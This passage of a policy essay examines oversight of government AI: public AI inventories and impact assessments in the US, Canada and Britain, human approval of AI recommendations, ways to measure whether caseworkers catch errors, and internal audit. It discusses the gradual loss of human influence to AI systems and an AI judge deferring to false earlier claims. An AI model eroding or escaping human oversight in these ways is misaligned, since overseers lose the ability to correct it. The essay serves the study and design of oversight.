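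Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. An outsider cannot tell whether a blank field means that the safeguard is missing or only that it was not reported. The US tax inspector general has also reported missing assessments.

### Canada's score and Britain's record

Canada grades automated decision systems by impact instead of dividing them into high-impact and other systems. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire in which each answer carries points. Some questions concern risk, such as how much a decision affects someone's health or income and whether the effect is reversible. Others concern mitigation, such as whom the department consulted and how it checks its data.

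Under the scoring rules that the government has published, the risk answers produce a raw score, *R*, as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the tool cuts the raw score by 15 per cent:

*final score = 0.85 × R* if mitigation is at least 80 per cent, and *R* otherwise.

A score of up to 25 per cent puts the system at level I, up to 50 at level II, up to 75 at level III, and anything higher at level IV. The duties increase with the level, and from level II the department must get an expert review. Systems at levels I and II can make decisions without a person, but at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision.

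Suppose the benefit system has a raw score of 56 per cent, which puts it at level III. Strong mitigation answers lower the score to 47.6 per cent, which is level II, and the department may then let the system refuse claims without a human decision. A few points on questions about consultation and data checks can therefore determine whether a caseworker makes the final decision. The department answers the questions itself, but it must publish the results, so outsiders can see which answers produced the level and dispute them. An American agency that finds its system's output is not a "principal basis" for decisions gives outsiders much less information with which to dispute that finding.

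The main weakness of impact assessments has been that few are published. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 303 automated tools in Canada, of which only 4 per cent had a publicly available government assessment.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for a public record, with a short summary for general readers and a longer technical part. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Central departments have had to use it since 2024, under government policy rather than statute. The template includes questions about how often staff use a tool, how it fits into the decision and what human review there is. It produces no score, and poor answers do not prevent the tool's use. EU law will require a fundamental rights impact assessment for certain high-risk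 uses.

### What stays off the list

Definitions exclude some systems before anyone considers their risk. OMB's definition leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme, caused harm using simple arithmetic, so a similar scheme could arguably stay out of the US inventory. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, under that name in the federal register. They could not tell whether the government had left it out or listed it under another name, but in either case a refused applicant would probably have trouble finding it.

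Security exemptions leave more AI uses out of the public inventories. The Department of Defense does not have to inventory its individual uses, and intelligence agencies and AI inside national security systems are exempt. The Justice Department says its inventory is incomplete because it withheld some information under existing laws and policies, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. OMB forbids agencies to withhold an entry to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment, but the public cannot check why an agency withheld an entry it has never seen. Agencies must still publish how many of their withheld uses have a waived safeguard.

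General office software is harder to deal with because agencies are not hiding it. OMB lets them report 20 common uses collectively, including summarising long reports, writing first drafts of briefings, sorting incoming email and searching the agency's own files. An official who uses AI for these routine tasks can lose sight of the evidence before she signs a decision. OMB's deputy director for management said at an event covered by FedScoop that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

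An agency still has to report a chatbot separately when its use is high-impact. But if a caseworker pastes medical reports into the office chatbot and works from the summary, her managers may not know that the chatbot is part of a benefit decision. A separate entry for every word processor would make the important systems hard to find, so it makes more sense to register uses by task. The office could list the summarising of claim evidence, whichever software its staff use.

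Agencies also classify their own systems. In the 2025 inventory, they determined that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their higher-risk status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these reclassifications follow from a change in the rules, since the Biden administration's test also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome.

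The narrower test is poorly suited to detecting gradual capture, because an agency can say that the caseworker's judgment is the principal basis for a refusal even if she has followed the system's last thousand recommendations. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover more trivial uses, but nobody would have to guess how much weight an official gives to a recommendation.

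Finally, an agency that leaves a system out faces little consequence. M-25-21 sets no penalty for omission and creates no rights for the public. The SBA, for example, had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024 and promised on its website to publish an inventory by that December, but did not publish one until March 2026. Officials could not tell GAO why, because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left.

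That first inventory listed seven AI uses as having become operational in 2025, but officials said that all seven were in early development and had no end users. The agency accepted GAO's recommendation to write proper reporting procedures, and a House bill, the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would require it to write them.

The problem extends beyond the SBA, which is a small agency. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO told 15 to add required information to their inventories. In Australia, the Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies and found that only four disclosed automated decision-making. Some of the other 19 may have had nothing to disclose. A register could settle this by requiring a signed statement from each agency that uses no automated decision-making. OMB already asks US agencies that do not use AI to say so in a public notice.

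### The cost of the paperwork

Every required form causes some delay, which can hurt the people the form is meant to protect. If the benefit system would cut a three-month wait to an hour, each month spent assessing it leaves claimants without money they are owed. Caputo argues that American administrative law has added procedures in this way for decades, making government slower and harder to understand. He gives the example of a recent change to a single number, the national limit on fine particles in the air. The change took three years, required officials to process 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble.

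AI rules add to the requirements agencies already face. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers can struggle to work out when in a purchase to do risk and impact assessments. Officials at one agency told GAO that the process for authorising new technology, including commercial AI tools, was very complex, though that process mostly concerns security and also applies to ordinary software. Brookings attributes slow adoption to a shortage of technical staff, a risk-averse culture, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust. There is little evidence on how much time impact assessments add.

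The usual reply is to scale the duties to the risk, as the US rules already do. About 88 per cent of the uses in the 2025 inventory are not classed as high-impact, so agencies must list them in the inventory but need not apply the minimum practices. Agencies can also combine approvals for similar uses. The time an assessment takes also seems short relative to the work a large system does. If an assessment takes 400 staff hours and the system handles 100,000 claims, the assessment adds about 14 seconds per claim. For a small agency with 200 cases, it adds two hours per case, and sharing an assessment with other agencies would make more sense.

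Scaling assessments to risk works only if systems are classified correctly. An agency can avoid nearly all of the work by calling a system low-risk, and the team that knows enough to classify a system is often the team that wants it. Someone who isn't judged on launching the systems could give a second opinion on those near the boundary, which would take far less work than fully assessing every system.

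### What an entry cannot show

Even a complete and accurate register would leave out how much officials rely on a listed system. OMB asks whether an agency has trained the people who use a high-impact system and whether affected people can appeal, but not how often staff follow the output or how long they spend on a case. The SBA's consolidated list, described on the page *AI inventory* (2026), includes estimated numbers of licences. That is a step towards measuring use, but an employee with a licence may never open the tool or may use it for every decision.

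Canada's federal register has the same gap. The government released the first edition in November 2025, listing 409 systems across 42 institutions. Das and colleagues counted all the entries by user, developer, status and data source, then coded the descriptions using a framework covering human discretion, bureaucratic processes and algorithmic decision-making. The counts are more reliable than the interpretation, because the first author did the initial coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion, without measuring how often independent coders would agree.

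They found that 86.3 per cent of the systems were for government employees. Only 21.4 per cent used personal information, though the entries for another 24.4 per cent did not specify data practices. Outside vendors had developed 38.1 per cent, including 46 systems from Microsoft. The entries described efficiency and technical capabilities at length but rarely explained how staff learn to interpret an output or what they should do when it is wrong.

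The 86.3 per cent figure could be falsely reassuring because it describes only who operates the systems, and a tool used by staff can seriously affect people who never see it. One system used by border agency employees draws on 28 banks of personal data, the most of any in the register, to help flag high-risk travellers and goods. The entry gives almost no detail about how officers review a match, so a reader cannot tell whether officers often dismiss flags or in practice stop whoever is flagged.

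The study covers only what the register contains, so officers may well follow careful procedures that nobody recorded. A better entry would report how many decisions the system contributed to in the past year, how often staff departed from its recommendations, and how many of the resulting decisions were overturned on appeal. The benefit office would already hold most of these figures. A low rate of disagreement would not by itself prove that caseworkers had stopped checking the system's recommendations.

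## Human approval of AI recommendations

The most common safeguard for government AI is to require a person to approve what the system proposes. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that this requirement is quickly becoming the default in American public-sector policy, from the White House's national framework to new state bills. In theory, human review leaves accountability unchanged. This works only if reviewers notice a good share of the wrong recommendations, and a signed approval doesn't show whether they do.

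### Where the person comes in

In the benefit office, the caseworker signs every refusal. Reviewing each case gives her a chance to stop any error before it reaches a claimant, but it leaves her only six minutes for each file.

The office could instead let the system decide claims and have a reviewer decide a random sample of them again from the original evidence. Reviewing 200 of 10,000 claims would give a fair estimate of how often the system is wrong, but no one would review the other 9,800.

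In review on appeal, a person checks only the cases that claimants contest. This takes little staff time and directs attention to people who think the office has wronged them. However, a claimant who is ill or confused by the decision letter may never appeal, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too high.

Finally, an official may have the power to halt the whole system. This suits agentic AI, which can finish a transaction before anyone could approve it. But the official has to notice that something is wrong, and the office needs another way to pay people while the system is off.

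### Two European rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their views and contest the outcome.

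Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a caseworker's signature can take a decision outside the article. Europe's data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a system that recommends refusals might count as the decision-maker if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

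Once it takes effect, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These include systems that assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reverse or ignore an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the office that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

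Article 14 is the more practical of the two rules because it describes what overseers must be able to do. But neither rule sets a minimum share of errors overseers must catch. An office could have trained staff and a working stop button and still miss most of the wrong refusals.

### Do officials notice errors?

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may reject its advice, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms, since they can blame the person who approved the decision.

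"The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, though someone still has to produce the evidence.

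The experimental evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

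This result is not evidence of automation bias, meaning a tendency to defer more to machines than to human experts. It also does not show that the civil servants caught errors, because the result would be the same if they followed bad advice equally often from an algorithm and an expert.

In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, and it occurred whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers think had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, their alertness may fade as they forget the scandal.

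Results also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers have a reason to finish quickly. These workers had no stake or expertise in what they judged, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. That is encouraging for caseworkers, although an expert in an experiment may have far more time per case than a caseworker who clears eighty files a day.

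In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-welfare tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had other information about each family besides the score.

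These older results may not carry over to language models. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort government AI into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. They found that 41 per cent of the papers they reviewed drew broader conclusions than the systems studied could support. A risk score gives an official a number to compare with the file, while a language model also supplies fluent reasons that make its answer seem more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out.

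Newer experiments show that language models can help public-service workers. In Los Angeles, researchers tested caseworkers from nonprofit organisations on difficult questions about programmes such as food stamps, drawn from a bank of 770 with expert-verified answers. Seeing a chatbot's suggestions raised accuracy by an average of 40 per cent over a control group, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) qualifies this in its summary of a caseworker trial, which says that chatbots help when they are accurate. In a 14-week pilot in real offices, use of the chatbot tended to decline, so these caseworkers did not simply come to depend on it over time.

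Another randomised trial, published in March 2026, tested generative AI as a fact-finding aid for examiners who adjudicate cases. Examiners who used the system rated it highly, and their work was much better than the office's historical results. But their work was no better or faster than that of a control group in the same test setting. The system may have made different examiners' results more alike. An office that only compared its work before and after adopting the system would have wrongly credited the AI with the improvement.

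Neither result shows how often staff reject a wrong answer. Many productivity trials do not show this either. For example, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland that measured how generative AI affected performance on complex knowledge tasks.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) comes closer to answering the question, though its participants were not officials. They answered questions after seeing a guess from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now far out of date. The guess swayed them less when it was wrong, which suggests some ability to spot errors. But those who saw only the guess were right 69 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, so on balance their changes to its answers made them less accurate. Participants who also saw arguments did better on questions where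 the guess was wrong, though this comes from an exploratory analysis.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size appears to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. A benefit office therefore has to test its caseworkers on its own system rather than assume they will perform like the participants in an experiment elsewhere.

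### Two offices with the same override rate

The override rate is the share of recommendations that staff reject. Suppose it is 2 per cent in two benefit offices, neither of which ever rejects a correct recommendation. Office A's system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and its caseworkers catch every error. Office B's system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and its caseworkers catch 40 per cent of the errors.

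| For every 1,000 cases | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 50 |
| Errors caught, which are the overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Errors let through | 0 | 30 |

A manager who looks only at overrides would think the two offices were equally good. In symbols,

*o = e × k*

where *o* is the override rate, *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *k* is the share of errors that staff catch. Many combinations of *e* and *k* give the same *o*.

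The office can measure *k* by planting errors. A tester takes old files that experts have already decided, changes the names, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and mixes them into the queue. If caseworkers catch 40 out of 100, the estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of

*0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.10*

or roughly 30 to 50 per cent. This office cannot be Office A, where caseworkers would have caught all 100.

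The system's error rate is the override rate divided by the catch rate, 0.02 / 0.40, or 5 per cent. That is 50 errors per 1,000 cases, of which reviewers catch 20 and miss about 30. If the override rate is exact, the interval for the catch rate implies that they miss between 20 and 47. Planting 400 errors instead of 100 would make the interval about half as wide.

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reacts.

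Tests with planted errors can overestimate how many real errors caseworkers catch. Caseworkers who learn that a test is under way will check more carefully, which is welcome if the tests are permanent but makes the results of a one-month campaign look too good. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. A recommendation that contradicts the doctor's letter is much more obvious than a summary that leaves the letter out, so the tester should plant omissions too. And people tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, so planting many errors will also inflate the results.

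To keep planted errors rare, the office could limit them to one file in a hundred. A caseworker who handles eighty files a day would then need 125 working days to see 100 planted errors, but ten caseworkers together would see that many in less than three weeks. The test can therefore produce results for an office much sooner than for an individual.

Real caseworkers also reject some correct recommendations. Any such rejections among the 2 per cent are new mistakes, and they cause the calculation above to overstate the system's error rate. Experts would have to decide a sample of the overridden cases again to estimate how many there are.

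### Measuring a whole administration

A catch rate suits decisions that have a right answer, such as whether a claimant meets the conditions in a statute. A policy paper for a minister usually has no single right answer, but officials can record who first suggested each option in it. If the share of options added by officials falls from half to almost none over several years, the AI system now sets the range of choices. Officials could add token options to improve the figure, so the office should also track how often ministers choose an option that officials added.

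Time per decision is relatively easy to collect, but the average doesn't show how carefully officials review the evidence, because some claims are simple and take little time. A better measure is the share of approvals made faster than anyone could read the evidence. If a caseworker approves a forty-page file in 90 seconds, she has relied on the AI system's summary, even if the procedure requires her to read the file.

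The most demanding test is a drill in which one team works without the AI system for a few days, finding the documents, deciding the claims, writing the letters and making the payments itself. The office records the backlog, the errors and any step that nobody knew how to do. A drill tests the whole process, whereas having staff decide a sample of files without AI tests only their judgment. Hospitals rehearse for computer failures in a similar way. Some claimants would wait longer during a drill, so it makes sense to start with one small team.

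Kulveit and colleagues propose political indicators on a much larger scale. These cover how complex legislation is, what role AI plays in legal processes, policymaking and the security services, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

| Measure | Warning sign | In use or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Few overrides but many successful appeals | Offices can calculate it from case records, but US rules do not require it |
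| Catch rate on planted errors | Staff miss most planted errors | In use for airport baggage screening, proposed for AI recommendations |
| Time per decision | Approvals faster than anyone could read the file | Case software can record it, but using it to test oversight is a proposal |
| Options that officials add | A falling share, or ministers never choose them | Proposed |
| Drill without the system | Staff cannot complete essential steps | In use for computer failures in hospitals, proposed for AI |
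| Complexity of legislation | People need AI to understand the law | Proposed by Kulveit and colleagues |
| Role of AI in law, policy and security | AI does a growing share of the work | Proposed, with partial data from AI registers and from the study of AI text in British parliamentary motions |
| Effect of democratic mechanisms | Votes and consultations no longer change outcomes | Proposed by Kulveit and colleagues |

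The office measures give earlier warning than the political indicators and help a manager see what to fix. They would miss a case where every office oversees its AI well but elections no longer affect what the offices do. The political indicators could in principle reveal that, but they move slowly and have many causes. Legislation, for example, was growing more complex long before language models existed. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question how to distinguish helpful AI assistance from a harmful loss of human influence. The drill gives a partial answer, because an office that works faster with AI but can still manage without it has kept the ability to take the work back.

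### What stops people from overriding

Workload is the most obvious obstacle. Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025). Research on aviation, medicine and the military supports him. People are especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load, according to a review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* warns that new technology may also bring more work and new kinds of errors for public administrators who have little control over it.

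Blame is a less visible obstacle. Suppose the caseworker thinks there is a probability *p* that the recommendation is wrong. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she gets an amount of blame *b*. If she overrides a correct one, she gets *B*. To keep her expected blame as low as possible, she should override only when

*p > B / (B + b)*

If an official would be blamed equally for following a wrong recommendation and for overriding a correct one, she overrides as soon as she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If overriding a correct recommendation brings four times as much blame, she has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the system is wrong. Training does not change this calculation, but managers can by treating a reasoned override as good work even when it turns out to be mistaken, and by asking for reasons when someone follows a doubtful recommendation as well as when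 she rejects one.

Some systems are also too fast or too complex for anyone to approve each step. If an agentic system handles 10,000 claims a day in 20 steps each, it takes 200,000 steps a day. Reviewing each step for ten seconds would take about 556 hours, which would require some 70 full-time reviewers. Officials would do better to approve limits on what the agent may do, require a signature for steps that are hard to reverse, and keep the power to halt it.

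The power to halt the agent is weaker if the office can no longer process claims by hand, because stopping the agent then also stops people's payments. An official will hesitate to do that on suspicion alone. The drill described above is the best way to make her threat to stop the agent credible.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that human review can keep up, since AI decisions may become too complex to review meaningfully without more AI. Caputo is more hopeful, arguing that AI could help overseers question large records and expose the assumptions behind a decision, and that overseers can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions. The work of oversight would then grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Reusing evaluations seems suited to recurring errors, such as a rule that mishandles every back pain claim, but a general evaluation will not find a letter missing from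 a particular file.

### Better ways to review

Doing fewer but deeper reviews to manage the workload can catch fewer errors overall if the files are chosen at random. Suppose a caseworker has eighty files a day and four contain wrong recommendations. If she spends six minutes on each file and catches 40 per cent of errors, she catches 1.6 a day on average. If she instead spends the same eight hours reviewing eight random files for an hour each, those files contain only 0.4 errors on average. Even if she catches 95 per cent of them, that is an average of 0.38 a day.

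Deeper reviews catch more errors only if the office can choose the right files. In this example, the eight files would have to contain at least 42 per cent of the day's errors. The office could select refusals, cases with conflicting medical reports and claims like those others have won on appeal. It should still choose some files at random, or it would never learn about errors in the cases it considers safe. A deep review can also uncover the cause of an error, and fixing that cause could correct hundreds of later decisions.

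Another reply is to have the caseworker write down her decision and reasons before she sees the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that this kind of procedure reduces over-reliance on AI. Showing people the AI's explanation can increase over-reliance, and tends to help only when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. So an explanation that links each claim to a page in the medical file is more useful than a persuasive paragraph.

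Requiring caseworkers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has drawbacks. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Deciding first also takes up much of the time the AI was meant to save, since the caseworker has to do the work herself. The method fails if she bases her first decision on the system's one-page summary. An office could reserve it for refusals that would leave someone without income, plus a small random sample of other cases to keep staff in practice.

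A second AI system could check the first one faster than any caseworker could. Office B lets through 30 errors in every 1,000 cases. If a second system catches half of those, 15 remain, but if it makes the same mistakes as the first, all 30 may remain. If it catches half but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 950 correct recommendations, the caseworker receives about 48 false alarms along with the 15 real errors, so fewer than one flag in four identifies a real error. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an aid.

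The second system can also defer to the first. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the underlying evidence. One remedy is to give the second system the evidence without the first system's recommendation, much like having a caseworker decide before seeing the recommendation. Telling the second system to ignore earlier claims is riskier because, in the same experiments, suppressing the influence of those claims could also remove helpful corrections.

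A second system is therefore most useful for deciding where people should focus their limited capacity for deep review, for example on cases where the two systems disagree. The office can measure its catch rate with the same planted errors it uses to test its caseworkers. It should plant some in cases where both systems agree, since no disagreement would prompt anyone to check those.

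## Internal audit and inspectors general

A benefit office that plants errors in its own files has a reason to make them easy to spot, because its managers are accountable for the score. Governments therefore also use internal audit, in which a unit inside the government body checks a system that other staff run. In the United States, inspectors general do much of this work. They are watchdog offices inside federal agencies that report to both the agency head and Congress.

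### Who checks whom

In the benefit office, the caseworkers and the technical team run the AI system. They test updates, watch for odd results and correct mistakes. A risk and compliance team sets the rules for this work, reviews the impact assessment and can delay a change. Internal auditors check both groups. Because they didn't choose the system or write the rules, they are free to report useless rules as well as violations.

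Internal auditors need to report to someone other than the person whose work they judge. They usually report to an audit committee, a small group that often includes outside members. The committee approves the audit plan and hears the findings directly. If the chief auditor answered to the manager who bought the AI system, that manager could narrow the audit or cut its budget.

Inspectors general detect waste, fraud and abuse through independent audits and investigations (Garvey, 2021, *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*). An agency head supervises the inspector general but, with a few exceptions, may not stop an audit. The findings go to Congress as well as the agency, so the agency has trouble hiding them.

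The research and analytics unit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, compiles the agency's AI inventory and is also one of its most active users of AI. The IRS policy on AI governance makes a senior adviser responsible for independent reviews of high-impact uses, and lets that adviser overrule officials who claim that a use is not high-impact. The same adviser can also certify pilots that skip some of the minimum safeguards. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) therefore has to check those exceptions independently of the adviser.

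### An audit of one system, step by step

Auditors examining the disability benefit system would first choose which decisions, months and model versions to cover. For this they need a complete list of systems. TIGTA chooses its subjects partly from earlier findings, requests from Congress and suggestions from the agency's own leaders, according to its *Annual Program Plan* (2025).

The list an auditor works from can matter a great deal. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the IRS had 225 AI uses in its inventory in December 2025, while FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that the Treasury's public inventory listed 61 for the IRS. The two lists may count different things, but an auditor who used only the shorter one could miss many systems on the longer one.

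Next the auditors collect documents, including the impact assessment, test results, instructions to caseworkers and a record of every change. They check the dates as well as the content. An assessment signed after launch cannot have informed the decision to launch, and an assessment of last year's model may be of little use in judging this year's.

To test the data, the auditors compare a sample of the system's records with the original medical reports. They also test the figures that managers use to judge performance. TIGTA found that the IRS's data on its chatbots was too unreliable to establish whether they were working effectively, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

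Re-running old cases is harder. The auditors need the exact model version, its settings and instructions, and the claimant's documents as they stood when the case was decided. Suppose they run 400 back pain claims through the versions from before and after a supplier's update. The old version recommends 100 refusals and the new one 120. If everything else stayed the same, the update probably raised refusals by a fifth. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditors should run each claim several times to see how much of the gap is chance. If the supplier has switched off the old version, the auditors cannot make the comparison.

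Re-running shows whether a system is consistent, not whether it is right. For that, experts have to decide a random sample of claims from the original evidence. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If they check *n* claims and find no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true error rate is roughly

*3 / n*

The limit is 5 per cent with 60 claims and 1 per cent with 300. An error rate of 1 per cent would still mean 1,000 wrong decisions a year in an office that decides 100,000 claims.

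The auditors interview caseworkers separately from their managers. If a manager says staff may reject any recommendation, the auditors look in the logs for rejections and ask what happened to the people who made them. For each finding, the auditors set out the rule, what they saw, why it happened and what harm could follow. Managers reply in writing, ideally naming a date and a responsible official. At the follow-up, the auditors should repeat the test the system failed, since a new policy document does not prove that anyone follows it.

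### Five AI uses at the tax agency

In September 2026 TIGTA reported on five deployed high-impact AI uses at the IRS. All five help select the agency's work and draw on its central Compliance Data Warehouse, according to ExecutiveGov. Two had no documented impact assessment. The IRS had assessed the other three under guidance that predated M-25-21, the White House memorandum that now governs such uses.

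TIGTA also looked for records of data-quality testing. It found documents describing the testing procedures for one use but none for the other four. Program managers and data scientists said their teams had checked the data and judged it fit for purpose. They may well have done so, but without records nobody else can repeat the checks or find out what they covered.

Managers in the IRS's research and analytics unit agreed that better records would help, but they "did not prioritize" documenting or standardising the checks, according to a passage of the report quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. They also said that by July 2026 the Treasury had not sent the IRS any guidance on implementing the memorandum. The lack of guidance is a weak excuse, because agencies had to comply by April and the IRS had introduced its own AI governance policy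 in February.

The IRS accepted both of TIGTA's recommendations. In a reply dated 21 September, its acting chief data and analytics officer, Lucia Lykke, promised to complete impact assessments for the deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, about seven months after the federal deadline. The agency said standard procedures for evaluating data quality had been in place since 13 July. It is unclear whether the IRS met the November date.

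The warehouse's internal web page advises staff not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions, ExecutiveGov reports. This finding is less prominent than the missing forms but may matter more, since selecting tax returns for examination looks very much like an operational decision. An impact assessment could have required someone to explain why the data was good enough anyway.

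TIGTA's findings do not show that the models picked the wrong taxpayers, and five uses are too few to support conclusions about the other 220. An earlier TIGTA audit, *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, came closer to measuring results. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the audit found that a high percentage of the examinations produced by the selection models ended with no change in tax. Those examinations took up taxpayers' time and brought in no money. A fair judgment of the models would also require knowing how often examinations of returns chosen by people, or at random, end the same way.

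### Why a clean audit can miss gradual capture

Even if the IRS completed every missing form, its officials could still gradually lose influence to AI. Auditors mostly test systems one at a time against written rules, so they can miss a loss of influence that builds up through many uses, each of which the rules permit.

Suppose the benefit office uses one AI tool to search the medical file, another to summarise it and a third to recommend a decision. Separate audits find that a caseworker reviews each tool's output, as the rules require. But she checks the recommendation only against the summary, and the summary only against the documents the search returned, so nobody looks at the documents the search left out. Each audit passes because the auditors take the previous tool's output as given.

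The rules also give auditors no basis for objecting to an office's total use of AI. If the office adds a tenth permitted tool, an auditor may suspect that officials now decide very little, but cannot write a finding unless someone broke a rule. Managers may not know the total. In March 2026, GAO found that nobody at the IRS was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency.

To audit the whole decision process, auditors would start with individual decisions instead of systems. They could draw 60 refusals at random and trace each one back to the claimant's original evidence. They would record which person or system selected the documents, wrote the summary and proposed the answer, and when an award stopped being a realistic outcome. Experienced staff would then decide the same claims without AI. If the auditors repeated this each year, they could see whether officials were contributing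 less.

Auditors would also trace who can change the instructions behind all the tools. Ten small tools from ten suppliers carry a different risk from ten tools that one office in the ministry can alter overnight. At ten hours a file, tracing 60 refusals takes 600 hours, or about a third of an auditor's working year. The results would be easier to act on if the department adopted a rule for the whole process, such as requiring someone to read the original medical evidence before any refusal.

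### Can a president dismiss the auditors?

Auditors who embarrass a government need some protection from it. In January 2025, President Trump removed at least 17 inspectors general, according to an article in Lawfare (2025). *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings* (Shane, 2025) reported that they included the inspectors general for the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Trump did not give Congress the 30 days' notice that a 2022 law requires before such removals.

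The Lawfare article argues that the removals were probably lawful anyway because the notice rule is probably unconstitutional. It says the same law's limits on replacements are valid and will probably make it hard, but not impossible, for a president to fill the vacancies with loyalists. Several of the dismissed officials sued. In September 2025 a federal district judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had broken the notice law but declined to reinstate them, because he could give notice and remove them again 30 days later. The law can therefore make a dismissal slower and more public, but it does not keep an inspector general in office.

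In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court strengthened the president's power over other watchdogs and regulators. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it struck down, by six votes to three, a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulator, only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court reasoned that officers who wield executive power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them at will.

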